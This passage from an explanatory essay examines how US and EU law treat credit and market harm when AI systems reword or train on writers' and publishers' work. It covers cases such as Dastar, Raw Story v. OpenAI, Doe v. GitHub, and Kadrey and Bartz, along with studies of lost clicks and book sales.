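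*Like Company v. Google* comes closer to that question. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, had reported a singer's plan to bring dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. When a user asked Google's chatbot about the article, it gave a detailed summary, and the publisher sued. In April 2025 a Hungarian court referred the case to the EU Court of Justice. It asked whether such an answer infringes a press publisher's rights, whether training a model counts as copying, whether the text and data mining exception covers that training, and whether a chatbot's provider is responsible for what the chatbot displays. The Court of Justice interprets the EU rules, and the Hungarian court must apply that interpretation to the facts.

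EU law gives press publishers a special right over online uses of their articles for two years after publication. It doesn't cover individual words, very short extracts or the facts in a story. The Hungarian court's question about the chatbot's answers concerns text that is partly identical to a publisher's page, so the Court of Justice could answer it without ruling on summaries that share only the facts.

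## Does the law protect an author's credit?

A columnist who passes off a reporter's explanation of hospital overcharging as her own probably hasn't infringed copyright. The reporter may only want to be named as the source, but American law gives her almost no way to require that. The rules that come closest protect credit only when someone has also copied her expression.

### The Eisenhower videos

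Trademark law once looked like a way to protect an author's credit. The Lanham Act, the main US trademark statute, forbids falsely designating the origin of goods, and some courts had applied this to sellers who put their own name on someone else's work, which lawyers call reverse passing off.

The Supreme Court closed off most such claims in *Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox* (2003). Fox had a television series made from *Crusade in Europe*, Dwight Eisenhower's 1948 book about the Allied campaign in the Second World War, but didn't renew the series' copyright, which expired in 1977. In 1995 a company called Dastar copied the series, cut it to about half its length, retitled it and sold it on video without mentioning Fox. According to the Supreme Court's summary of the case, the appeals court had called this a "bodily appropriation" and ruled for Fox.

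In *Dastar Corp. v. Twentieth Century Fox Film Corp*, all eight justices who took part agreed that the Lanham Act does not prevent what Scalia (2003) called "the unaccredited copying of a work", at least when the work is out of copyright. *Lanham Act Does Not Prevent Unaccredited Copying* (New York Law Journal, 2003) explains that the "origin" of goods means whoever produced the physical product, not the author of the ideas or words in it. Dastar had made its own videos, so it could put its own name on them.

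Scalia mainly argued that copyright law already deals with copying, and that it lets the public copy without attribution once a copyright has expired. A trademark claim would have given Fox back part of a right it had lost. Scalia also doubted that courts could work out who deserved the credit: Fox, the company that produced the series for Fox, or the wartime camera crews whose film the series used. The Court declined to begin a "search for the source of the Nile and all its tributaries". Deciding whom to credit would be even harder for a chatbot's answer that merges text from five newspapers.

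One objection is that naming a source takes very little effort and doesn't stop anyone from copying. Scalia replied that a copier who named Fox might be sued for implying that Fox had approved the videos.

Lower courts have mostly applied *Dastar* to works still in copyright too, because the copyright owners can sue for infringement instead. An infringement suit offers some help to a newspaper whose article someone has copied closely, but none to a reporter who lost only an idea.

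### Section 1202

Section 1202 of the copyright statute, which Congress passed in 1998 as part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, protects "copyright management information". Crouch (2024) explains in *Raw Story v. OpenAI* that this includes titles, authors' and owners' names, terms of use and copyright notices. Nobody may intentionally remove or alter this information without permission if they know, or have reasonable grounds to know, that doing so will enable or conceal infringement. The U.S. Code's *Integrity of copyright management information* also prohibits knowingly supplying false information of this kind with intent to conceal infringement, which might cover an invented byline on a stolen article.

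Because the section requires a link to infringement, it can do little about plagiarism. A website that copies the hospital investigation and deletes the byline may well violate the section. The columnist doesn't, because she made no copy to remove a name from and had no infringement to conceal.

Section 1202 still attracts publishers, partly because courts have mostly not required them to register a work before suing under it. Infringement suits over US works normally do require registration, and few news sites register every article. Statutory damages can also be large, at $2,500 to $25,000 per violation (Truskowski, 2022). If a court counted 10,000 articles as one violation each, the minimum award would be $25 million.

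### Removing bylines before training

To turn web pages into training data, developers run them through a content extractor, a program that keeps the main text and discards menus, advertisements and footers. It often removes the byline and copyright notice too. OpenAI reported in its 2019 GPT-2 paper that it used two such programs, Dragnet and Newspaper.

Raw Story and AlterNet, two American news sites, sued OpenAI over this in February 2024, relying only on section 1202. Judge McMahon dismissed the case that November because they had not shown a concrete injury, which the Constitution requires of anyone who sues in federal court. The Supreme Court had held in 2021 that a breach of a statute isn't enough by itself, and that the harm must resemble one that courts have traditionally recognised. McMahon wasn't convinced that removing a name from a work caused such a harm if nobody then distributed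 the altered copy. She also thought ChatGPT was unlikely to plagiarise any particular article of theirs, which fits the very low rates of verbatim copying that experts later found in ChatGPT's logs.

Judge Jed Rakoff of the same court reached the opposite conclusion in a nearly identical case brought by The Intercept, another news site. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Intercept Media, Inc. v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), Rakoff saw the removal as causing "the same kind of property-based harms traditionally actionable in copyright". He let The Intercept pursue its claim that OpenAI had removed the information, but dismissed its other claims, including those against Microsoft.

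Judge Stein of the Southern District of New York (2025) agreed with Rakoff that publishers can have standing, the right to bring such a case. Stein let the *Daily News* and the Center for Investigative Reporting pursue their removal claims against OpenAI, but held that *The New York Times* had not alleged enough to support its own.

On December 4, 2026, the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, revived the Raw Story case. The court accepted that extracting the text involved unauthorised copying of the articles, a traditional form of infringement, and told the trial court to let the publishers amend their complaint (Raw Story, 2026). The vote was 2–1, according to *US Appeals Court Revives Raw Story's Copyright Case Against OpenAI* (Faisal, 2026). Judge Dennis Jacobs dissented, arguing that the publishers would have suffered the same harm if the copyright information had stayed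 attached.

Jacobs has a point, at least about credit. The majority accepted the copying as the injury, and OpenAI would have copied the articles even if it had kept every byline. The ruling helps publishers get into court, but the majority left open whether losing the credit is an injury in itself.

The publishers also have to prove what OpenAI knew and intended. In October 2026 they argued that OpenAI's extractors were designed to strip copyright information, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). PayAuthors reports that OpenAI disputes the claim. A developer could plausibly say that it wanted clean text and wasn't trying to hide who wrote it.

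Claims under section 1202 over the removal of authors' credit may depend largely on whether training is fair use. In June 2025 the judge in *Kadrey v. Meta* rejected the authors' section 1202 claim because he had found Meta's training to be fair use, so there was no infringement for the removal to conceal. Both sides in the OpenAI litigation have asked Stein to decide the fair use question without a trial, and on November 6 he accepted 56 briefs from outside groups (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). If Stein sides with OpenAI on training, the removal claims will probably fail too.

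### Does the copy have to be identical?

Rewording raises a different problem, because a reworded text is not the text that carried the author's name. *Doe v. GitHub* is the leading case. Programmers had published code on GitHub, a site for sharing software, under licences that let others reuse it if they kept the author's name and copyright notice. They complained that Copilot, a coding assistant trained on that code, could reproduce it without the name or the notice.

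In 2024 the trial judge, Jon Tigar, ruled that section 1202 covers only identical copies and that the programmers hadn't plausibly alleged any, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Tigar dismisses DMCA claims for CMI in Doe 1 v. GitHub* (2024). Under that rule, a website that deletes a byline and changes a few words in each sentence could avoid liability under the section, even if its copy infringed copyright. STM, a trade association of academic publishers, joined other publishers' groups and the Authors Guild in arguing on appeal that neither the statute's wording nor its purpose supports the requirement that copies be identical.

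The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California and other western states, ruled against the programmers on broader grounds on September 16, 2026. Miller (2026) wrote for the court in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* that Copilot doesn't remove information from an existing copy but creates "new works that never contained that information". The programmers lost even though they had submitted outputs that they called "essentially verbatim" copies of their code. On this reasoning, it hardly matters how close an output is to its source, because even a perfect copy counts as a new work that never included the author's name.

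The digital rights group EFF welcomed the decision in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim* (Mullin, 2026), which argues that the programmers were trying to stretch a narrow provision into a new source of liability. The court's reading fits the word "remove". But it means that a company can avoid liability under the section by having a model regenerate a text instead of copying the file, although the author loses her credit either way.

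The Ninth Circuit did not decide whether stripping names before training breaks the law, because the programmers had not properly raised that argument. A person who pastes an article into a chatbot without its byline has arguably also removed the byline from an exact copy, whatever the chatbot then writes.

| Case | Alleged removal | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw Story and AlterNet v. OpenAI | From articles, before training | Revived on December 4; the publishers may amend their complaint |
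| The Intercept, *Daily News* and Center for Investigative Reporting v. OpenAI | From articles, before training | Claims survived early challenges; requests for a ruling without trial are pending |
| The New York Times v. OpenAI | From articles, before training | Stein dismissed the claim in April 2025 |
| Doe v. GitHub | From code, in Copilot's output | Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal; contract claims remain |

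Other AI companies face similar claims. Anthropic says the GitHub decision supports dismissing a claim brought by music publishers, and the court set a hearing for October 21, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026). A California judge dismissed an artist's claim that Meta had stripped such information from training images, but let the artist try again, Law360's *Meta Staves Off 3D Artist's AI Training Suit, For Now* reports.

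### Moral rights

Many other countries treat credit as a separate right. Article 6bis of the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, gives authors the right to claim authorship of their work even after they have sold the copyright. It also lets them object to changes that would harm their honour or reputation. Lawyers call these moral rights because they protect the author's personal connection to the work rather than income from it.

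In France the right to be named lasts forever, and an author can't sign it away. In Germany it lasts as long as the copyright, which ends 70 years after the author's death. In either country, a freelance journalist who has sold an article to a magazine can still object if the magazine prints it under another name. In the United States the magazine would own the copyright, and the journalist would need a contract that promised a byline.

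The United States joined the Berne Convention in 1989 without adopting a general right of attribution. Congress thought existing laws were enough, including the part of the Lanham Act that *Dastar* later narrowed. A 1990 statute gives a right of attribution to painters, sculptors and some photographers, but not to writers. In 2019 the US Copyright Office suggested that Congress consider a new claim against people who knowingly remove an author's name to hide who wrote a work. Such a claim would come much closer to a law against plagiarism than section 1202 does, though it might still not cover paraphrases.

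Moral rights cover a paraphrase only if it keeps the author's protected expression. German law, for example, doesn't treat a new work as an adaptation if it is sufficiently distant from the original. An essayist could demand credit in Germany or France for images and jokes that remain in a reworded version. The hospital reporter could not demand credit for her explanation, because the law there doesn't protect ideas or facts either. European law gives writers a better claim to credit when somebody copies their expression, but it distinguishes copying expression from borrowing ideas in nearly the same way.

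In the Munich song lyrics case, GEMA also complained that ChatGPT had attributed altered lyrics to the songwriters. The court rejected that complaint, but GEMA won most of the rest of its case.

### Licences that require credit

An author can also make credit a condition of permission to copy, as Wikipedia's Creative Commons licence does. A link to the article is enough credit, but anyone who changes the text must also say that they changed it. Someone who ignores these conditions loses the permission, and the copy becomes an ordinary copyright infringement unless a defence such as fair use applies.

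American courts enforce such conditions. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a hobbyist had released model-train control software for free, on condition that users kept the authors' names and described any changes. A company used the code without meeting those conditions. The appeals court held that this could be copyright infringement, not just breach of contract, which makes it easier for an author to get a court order against the copier.

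However, a licence can't require credit from someone who didn't need permission, and the Creative Commons licence's own terms exclude uses the law already allows. Under the licence, xAI owes credit when its Grokipedia closely adapts a Wikipedia article, and some Grokipedia pages give it, but xAI owes nothing when Grokipedia takes only the facts and writes them up afresh, however much work the volunteers did to collect them.

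Even a clear breach may go unpunished, because the copyright in a Wikipedia article belongs to the contributors who wrote it. There may be hundreds of them, many known only by a username, and few would register a copyright and hire a lawyer over a missing link to the article.

### Universities, journals and newsrooms

Institutions can punish plagiarism that the courts can't, because their rules cover ideas as well as words. A university can fail a student or revoke a degree, a journal can retract a paper, and a newspaper can dismiss a reporter.

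These penalties can be heavier than any a court would impose. In 2011 the University of Bayreuth revoked the doctorate of Karl-Theodor zu Guttenberg, then Germany's defence minister, after volunteers found copied passages throughout his dissertation. He resigned from the government. Prosecutors identified 23 passages that might have broken copyright law, but dropped the case in return for a €20,000 payment to charity.

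Under the US rules on federally funded health research, plagiarism counts as misconduct only if the institution proves that the researcher acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. Someone who unwittingly publishes an idea that an AI research agent took from an uncited paper might not be guilty of misconduct, unless failing to check was reckless. Hosseini and Resnik want new definitions of misconduct to close this gap.

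Institutions also have power only over people who need something from them. Nota could dismiss the editor who reworded local reporters' stories, but the reporters' own newspapers could do nothing to him. Hong could reject the copied manuscripts but had nobody to report, since the named authors didn't exist. Neither an anonymous content farm nor the company behind a chatbot has a degree or press card to lose, so a reporter whose investigation appears in a chatbot's answer without her newspaper's name has no dean or editor to complain to.

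## What do writers and publishers lose, and which losses count in court?

A newspaper that can't force a chatbot to credit its reporter may care more about lost income. If people read her hospital investigation in the chatbot's answer instead of on the newspaper's website, the newspaper loses advertising income and perhaps new subscribers, even if the chatbot names the newspaper.

Writers and publishers can lose visits, sales or licence fees through market substitution, when people use a copy instead of the original. Many also fear market dilution. In this theory, large amounts of competing AI text lower the value of human writing, even where nobody copied a particular work. Researchers have mostly studied these losses as effects of AI in general rather than of rewording.

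### Lost visits

In 2024 Google began placing AI-written summaries above the links on many results pages, and publishers blame them for falling traffic. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) describes what 900 American adults did when they saw one. The adults had agreed to let Pew track their browsing, and about 18% of their 68,879 different Google searches in March 2025 produced a summary.

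| What the user did next | Page with a summary | Page without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked a search result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked a link in the summary | 1% | – |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

The summaries probably didn't cause the whole gap, because Google doesn't add them at random. They appeared for 60% of searches that began with a question word such as "who" or "when", but for only 8% of searches of one or two words. Somebody who asks when the *Hindenburg* burned wants a date and might not have clicked on anything even without a summary, while somebody who types the name of a newspaper is usually on the way to its website.

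Even if the summaries caused the whole gap, they would have removed about 6 clicks from every 100 searches that showed a summary. Averaged over all searches, that is about 1.1 clicks per 100, or 7% of the 15 clicks people would otherwise have made. The loss grows as Google shows more summaries. If half of all searches had one, the loss would be 20% by the same arithmetic.

Pew's figures measure the effect of getting an answer, which isn't quite the effect of rewording. The median summary was 67 words long, and 88% of summaries cited at least three sources, while 1% cited only one. A 67-word summary that merges three pages is very different from a retelling of one article. A reader who only wanted a date would have left satisfied even if Google had written the answer without using any newspaper's sentences.

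The economist Avi Goldfarb, whom OpenAI hired as an expert in the news lawsuits, studied ChatGPT instead. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that he used data on individual people to test whether starting to use ChatGPT changed how often they visited the publishers' websites, and found no effect. Two of the publishers, the Center for Investigative Reporting and The Intercept, had too few visitors in the data, so he looked at their overall traffic and again found no effect. According to OpenAI, the publishers' experts criticised his analysis but produced no measurements of their own.

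Goldfarb's result doesn't contradict Pew's, since Google's summaries could reduce visits to news sites even if ChatGPT doesn't. How much weight Goldfarb's result deserves depends on how small a drop in visits his data could have revealed. OpenAI adds that *The New York Times* passed its goal of 12 million subscribers in 2025 and that the newspaper's revenue has grown since ChatGPT's release. But the *Times* might have grown faster without ChatGPT, and its growth is a poor guide to how small local sites are doing, since they presumably depend more on people who find them through search.

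The clearest harm from rewording would be the visits that publishers lose to copied articles on other websites. In September 2025, the newspapers suing OpenAI asked the court to make the company disclose how its models help "pink slime" sites, which imitate real news outlets. The newspapers claim that these sites divert traffic and revenue from reputable publishers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Newspapers Demand OpenAI Disclose ChatGPT Use For 'Pink Slime'* (2025). The loss probably varies greatly, since hardly anyone seems to have read Nota's stories, while Brown Brothers Media claimed millions of page views a month. Researchers could measure it by comparing visits to stories that a content farm copied with visits to similar stories that it didn't copy.

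### Lost sales

A reworded or imitated book takes a sale from the original only if readers will accept it instead. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) tested whether readers might. They had writers from leading American creative writing programmes and three AI models write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 famous authors, including Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie. The judges were 28 people with the same training as the writers and 516 college-educated general readers. They compared a human passage with an AI passage, without knowing which was which, and chose the better written one and the one closer to the author's style.

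In one condition, the models worked from instructions and examples. In the other, the researchers gave ChatGPT extra training on one author's complete works at a time, for 30 of the authors.

| How the model learned the style | Readers | AI passage chosen for style | AI passage chosen for quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and examples | Trained writers | 29% | 27% |
| Instructions and examples | General readers | 51% | 57% |
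| Extra training on the author's books | Trained writers | 74% | 58% |
| Extra training on the author's books | General readers | 80% | 70% |

(The paper expresses its results as odds ratios, and the figures in the first two rows are conversions from those.)

The extra training and 100,000 words of output cost a median of $81 per author, about 0.3% of what the human writers would have charged for a manuscript of that length. The $81 excludes the work of turning raw output into a coherent novel. Pangram, an AI-text detector, caught 97% of the passages from ordinary prompts but only 3% of those from the specially trained models.

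An AI company could therefore cheaply make something that readers like better than a skilled imitation. The study doesn't show whether they would like it better than Atwood's own writing, which wasn't in the comparison. Readers didn't have to pay for a passage or read a whole book. The models wrote new scenes in an author's style, so the study is more about imitation than rewording, and copyright doesn't protect style.

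The most direct evidence on actual sales again comes from an expert OpenAI hired. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the authors' case, a separate brief with the same title, describes the economist Gregory Leonard's analysis of the authors' book sales. He found no general decline in sales after OpenAI launched its products and no statistically significant effect on prices. He also compared more than 100 of the books with a control group that OpenAI hadn't used for training, and the sales trends didn't differ significantly.

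Leonard's comparison is a good test of whether training on a book hurts that particular book, but a bad test of dilution, because large numbers of AI novels would compete with the books in the control group just as much. He also left out some of the authors' books because they sold too few copies, and those may be most at risk.

Nobody seems to have measured whether AI summaries reduce sales of the books they summarise. OpenAI argues that someone who wants to read Jonathan Franzen's 576-page novel *The Corrections* won't settle for a short summary, and says that George R. R. Martin's own website links to sites with chapter-by-chapter summaries of his books. Summaries do seem unlikely to replace novels. They are more likely to replace a 250-page business book that offers four pieces of advice, but that advice consists of ideas, which anyone may repeat.

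### Lost licence fees

AI companies pay for some text. The Authors Guild's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), filed jointly with novelists and other writers who are suing OpenAI, counts more than 120 publicly disclosed licences between AI companies and content owners. It puts spending on books alone at well over $1 billion. That total includes compensation for past use as well as licences, so it may include the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay in 2025 to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. If so, the settlement could account for most of the total, and a settlement doesn't show what a company would pay in an ordinary market.

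OpenAI replies that a market for individual books makes little economic sense, because its models train on hundreds of billions to tens of trillions of tokens and negotiating over each book would cost more than the book would be worth to the model. If a developer paid $1 billion for 10 trillion tokens, divided by length, a 100,000-word novel (about 133,000 tokens) would earn about $13. Books are probably worth more per word than the average web page, but the premium would have to be very large for the payment to matter to an author. Collective licensing would reduce negotiating costs, and the Authors Guild points out that the Copyright Clearance Center, which has sold photocopying licences for decades, now offers licences for AI.

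The loss of licence fees has the least to do with rewording. A developer that trains on a novel without paying causes this loss even if its model never produces a sentence that resembles the novel. Somebody who pastes a newspaper article into a chatbot and asks for a new version can take readers from the newspaper even if it has already sold the chatbot's developer a licence.

### The value of human writing

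The number of new books has grown so fast that writers could lose income even if nobody copies their work. NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* reports that Amazon's monthly e-book releases rose from about 120,000 in late 2022 to roughly 300,000 in late 2025. Amazon disputes growth on that scale but wouldn't share its own figures, according to FlowingData.

In *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (2026), the economists Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel estimate that more than half of the books released in 2025 contained AI text. They find that those books had fewer readers on average, but that the surge in releases also increased the number of books that found a modest audience. Readers benefited only slightly overall. Writers who were already publishing before the surge released more books, while their output without AI stayed about the same.

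That last result suggests that AI hasn't yet driven established authors to stop writing. But it doesn't show what they earn, and an author may keep writing for years while their income falls.

Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, looked at income more directly. They ran an AI detector on the full text of 14,419 randomly chosen self-published novels in genres such as romance and crime, all released on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026, and matched the books to daily sales records. Books with more than 25% AI text made up 20% of the sample and earned 11% of the revenue. But their share of sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% in the second quarter of 2026, and the best-selling one brought in $643,000.

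In the study, the number of books selling in a quarter grew 19-fold between early 2023 and early 2026 while revenue grew only 9-fold, so revenue per book fell by more than half. That average would have fallen even without AI, because the sample contains no books from before 2023. Every book was new in the first quarter, but many were three years old by 2026, and sales of most novels fade after the first few months.

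Chakrabarty and colleagues deal with this by also comparing books by their sales before release and in their first 90 days. By that measure, revenue per book still fell between the 2023 and 2025 releases in six of eight genres. Among books with no AI text, it fell in seven. The exception was the group covering fantasy and horror, where AI text appeared last and was least common, and where revenue per book without AI text rose 35%. Dilution would produce this pattern. But revenue per book rose in 2024 before it fell, eight genres is a small sample, and genres go in and out of fashion for reasons unrelated to AI. The researchers describe the evidence as observational.

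The study also contains some evidence of copying. Chakrabarty and colleagues searched the books for rare expressions, meaning ones that appear in at most five volumes on Google Books and nowhere in a very large snapshot of the web. Among top-selling books, those with substantial AI text contained more of these expressions than those with none, and the AI books with more of them earned more. But sharing rare expressions with earlier books is far from retelling one of them, and most of the AI novels may have had their own plots.

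Lam (2025) estimated AI's causal effect on a market for creative goods by comparing how affected and unaffected parts of the market changed over time. AI crowded out work made without it, but the quality and variety of what people could buy increased. Buyers can therefore gain from the same change that reduces human creators' income, which makes it harder to decide whether the law should treat that lost income as a harm.

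### Which losses count

The fourth fair use factor is about harm to the market for the copied work, but judges don't count every loss. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994), a case about a rap parody of "Oh, Pretty Woman", the Supreme Court said that a parody may destroy demand for a song just as a savage review can destroy demand for a play. Copyright doesn't prevent that kind of harm, because the parody or review doesn't replace the original. But judges do consider what would happen to the market if many people did what the defendant did.

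The leading decision for AI companies is *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), about Google's scanning of library books to build a search tool that shows short extracts. The appeals court in New York accepted that authors would lose some sales because of the extracts, but it required a "meaningful or significant" effect. It also held that many of those lost sales wouldn't count. A student who needs to know when Franklin Roosevelt caught polio may find the year in an extract and not buy the biography, but that lost sale doesn't count because the biographer's copyright doesn't cover historical facts.

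By that reasoning, much of what newspapers lose to AI answers may not count, however large the loss. OpenAI uses this reasoning to argue that even if ChatGPT paraphrases the facts in the publishers' articles, the lost visits are irrelevant to fair use. A newspaper needs to show that readers stayed away because the answer gave them the paper's protected expression, such as the structure and telling details of a long feature. Neither Pew nor Goldfarb tried to separate those readers from people who just wanted to know what happened.

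Novelists are in a better position, since they invent the events in their books. But they have less evidence that anyone reads a reworded version instead of the original, so their lawyers have focused on dilution.

### Kadrey and Bartz

Two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on dilution two days apart in June 2025. Both cases were about training language models on books.

| | *Bartz v. Anthropic* | *Kadrey v. Meta* |
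|---|---|---|
| Judge | William Alsup | Vince Chhabria |
| Training on the books | Fair use | Fair use, on the evidence the authors had presented |
| Lost licence fees for training | Don't count | Don't count |
| Market dilution | Doesn't count | Can count, but the authors hadn't proved it |
| Pirated copies | Keeping them in a permanent library wasn't fair use | Downloading them was part of a fair use |

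Alsup was willing to assume that AI would produce many books that competed with the authors' own. He thought this made no difference, because one could equally complain that "training schoolchildren to write well would result in an explosion of competing works". In his view, the Copyright Act exists to encourage new writing and doesn't protect authors against competition.

Chhabria found the comparison with schoolchildren unconvincing, since teaching a child to write is nothing like building a product that lets one person produce countless books with hardly any effort. If somebody buys a romance novel written by a model instead of one by a person, he reasoned, the model's novel has replaced the person's even if it copies none of its sentences. "[I]ndirect substitution is still substitution," he wrote. He doubted that AI books would take many sales from famous authors, whose readers look for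 them by name, but thought they might keep the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed.

Meta still won, because the authors had barely argued dilution and offered no meaningful evidence of it. Chhabria's view of dilution therefore didn't decide the case, and other judges can disregard it.

The scale is different from anything a school produces. Chakrabarty and colleagues mention an author known as Coral Hart, who reportedly released more than 200 romance novels under 21 pen names in a year and sold about 50,000 copies. OpenAI argues that a harm copyright doesn't recognise can't become a recognised harm just because there is more of it. That fairly describes the earlier cases, which dealt with losses caused by copied expression. But the statutory test concerns the effect of "the use" on the market, and the use here is copying whole books into a training set. If that copying enables a model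 to write saleable novels, Chhabria's reading seems at least as natural as Alsup's.

A judge who accepts dilution must still ask how much of it the copying caused. A model trained only on licensed books, out-of-copyright books and ordinary web pages might write romance novels nearly as well, in which case most of the AI-written books would have appeared anyway. The sales studies can't be used to measure the effect of the copying, because they compare markets before and after AI rather than markets with differently trained models.

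### The case before Judge Stein

In the lawsuits against OpenAI and Microsoft, Judge Stein has to follow the Second Circuit, the appeals court that decided the Google case, but not either California ruling. On September 4, 2026, the authors, the news publishers and both companies asked him to decide fair use without a trial. *Summary judgment briefing gets pushed back in OpenAI MDL suit* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) gives November 6 as the deadline for the last briefs. As of mid-November he had not ruled.

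#### The authors

The authors' request covers 194 books. The Authors Guild argues that AI novels are already flooding the market and compete even among the best sellers, and it relies heavily on Chhabria's reasoning. It rejects Alsup's comparison, arguing that a model isn't a child learning to read and can produce unlimited text at almost no cost. The Guild also cites a May 2020 statement by Jack Clark, then OpenAI's head of policy, as an admission that AI text threatened authors' work. Clark's words and the share of new books written by AI are blacked out in the public version of the brief.

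Much depends on who has to prove market harm. The Guild says that OpenAI must prove there is none as part of proving fair use. It cites a 2024 case in which the Second Circuit ruled against the Internet Archive, a nonprofit that lent out scanned books for free. The court relied partly on logical inferences about lost sales, without firm data. OpenAI answers with Leonard's sales figures and says that the authors have no comparable analysis. The Guild's legal point is sound, but lost sales are easier to infer from free copies of the same book than from different books in the same genre. Chhabria's ruling also shows that authors who don't present their own evidence can lose.

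The Guild argues that OpenAI had no good reason to copy the books because it could have built a working general-purpose model without them. It also argues that the copying harmed the market because the models can write competing books as a result of training on the authors' work. These arguments are in tension, but both could be true if a model trained without the books could write computer code and recommend a park but not produce a decent novel. The better such a model would have been at writing novels, the weaker the claim that copying caused the market dilution.

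Each side has a Second Circuit precedent on licence fees. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), an oil company's scientists had photocopied journal articles, and the court counted the lost fees because the Copyright Clearance Center was already selling photocopying licences. In *Bill Graham Archives v. Dorling Kindersley* (2006), a book about the Grateful Dead reproduced concert posters at a small size, and the court held that the owner couldn't demand fees for a use with a new purpose. OpenAI also argues that the Guild's argument is circular, since every fair user avoids a fee. A judge who finds that training has a new purpose will probably follow the poster case, so the dispute over licence fees may largely depend on the first fair use factor. The trial judge in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* counted such a loss, but Ross was building a direct competitor.

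#### The news publishers

The publishers argue that chatbot answers replace their articles. MLex's *News publishers move for judgment against Microsoft, OpenAI in US copyright case* (2026) reports that they quote Microsoft's lead lawyer, who said that chatbots "are actually designed to answer your question" instead of supplying links to read. According to PayAuthors' summary of their October brief, they say that copying articles to answer questions about the news has the same purpose as the articles. They also say that OpenAI and Microsoft carry the burden of proof on market harm.

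OpenAI replies that the publishers are confusing training with web search. According to PayAuthors, the publishers' request for judgment covers only training, while ChatGPT discusses current events by searching the web. OpenAI points out that more than 95% of the *Times* articles in the case appeared before the company was founded in 2015, and two-thirds before 1981. The publishers' works include a page of sports results from July 1941, and training a chatbot on such material doesn't lead readers to cancel their subscriptions.

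The age of the articles is a good argument about training, but it doesn't apply when ChatGPT retrieves this morning's news. On retrieval, OpenAI says that ChatGPT extracts facts and limits how many words it takes from any one source, and that in over 96% of the alleged copies it received only a short extract from the search engine Bing. OpenAI also says that publishers could have blocked its software and gave implied permission by not doing so. The *Times* waited nearly a year before blocking it. The publishers answer that copyright doesn't require owners to opt out, and that they had objected through their terms of use and the lawsuits themselves.

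*OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, thinks training was probably fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably isn't. This distinction fits the harms that researchers have measured. Lost visits come mainly from answers about things people would otherwise look up, and the system generating those answers usually has the source text in its input.

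#### The government and the outside briefs

The US government sided with OpenAI on September 1, three days before the parties filed. The Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) opens with the country's interest in a competitive AI industry. IPWatchdog's *DOJ Sides with OpenAI, Warns Obstacles to AI Development Threaten National Security* (2026) reports that the department urged Stein to find training fair and called Chhabria's treatment of the fourth factor "deeply flawed". The department also noted that people use language models to create. This is a reasonable objection to dilution, because some people who sell AI-assisted novels are authors, and copyright is supposed to encourage their work too.

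Federal agencies disagreed about the dilution theory. The US Copyright Office had accepted it in its 2025 report, but the Justice Department dismissed the Office's reasoning as "threadbare", according to Sterne Kessler's *IP Hot Topic*. Fischer and Flynn (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the department's filing surprised key agencies. Stein doesn't have to follow the filing. The department also treated training separately from what models later write, as Sag points out, so a ruling that adopted its argument would leave open whether a reworded article in a chatbot's answer infringes.

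Stein accepted 56 briefs from outside groups, and they divide roughly as expected. Hendrix lists publishers' associations, the Writers Guilds and the economist Joseph Stiglitz among the supporters of the authors and publishers. Technology trade groups, library associations and the writer Kevin Kelly support OpenAI and Microsoft. On October 30 OpenAI published extracts from 20 filings that favour fair use. As Rijo notes, it left out Wikimedia's and included one by Sag, who supports neither side.

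In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, Sag (2026) agrees with OpenAI that training is highly transformative and that copyright owners can't claim fees for it. He objects to the dilution argument, arguing that individual rights are "a poor fit" for speculative harms to writers as a group.

Suppose AI novels cut the income of 1,000 romance writers by a fifth, and the developer trained its model on books by 100 of them. All 1,000 suffer the same loss, but only those 100 can sue for copying. Each of them would find it hard to show that the copying caused her loss, because the model would write just as many romances without her books. If she did win, the court would compensate her for a loss that the other 900 writers also suffered, and they would get nothing.

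Writers can partly answer this, because judges consider what would happen if copying like the defendant's became widespread. Each writer can therefore point to the effect of copying everybody's books, not only her own. Sag also accepts that "indirect expressive substitution" may count in some circumstances. A plausible example is a company that spends about $81 training a model on one novelist's complete works and sells imitations to her readers. The novelist could at least show that the company used her books and targeted her readers. The 900 romance writers whose books the developer never copied would still have no claim.

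## If ideas have always spread by rewording, what is wrong with machines doing it?

Some of writers' losses to AI rewording come from uses that copyright deliberately allows, because people learn by restating what others have found out. Defenders of AI rewording see no reason to treat a machine differently. Techdirt complains that the media, lawmakers and judges are so distracted by the new technology that they condemn a harmless practice. Nobody needs permission to tell a friend what happens in a film, and a chatbot's plot summary does much the same thing.

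### Imitation and abridgement

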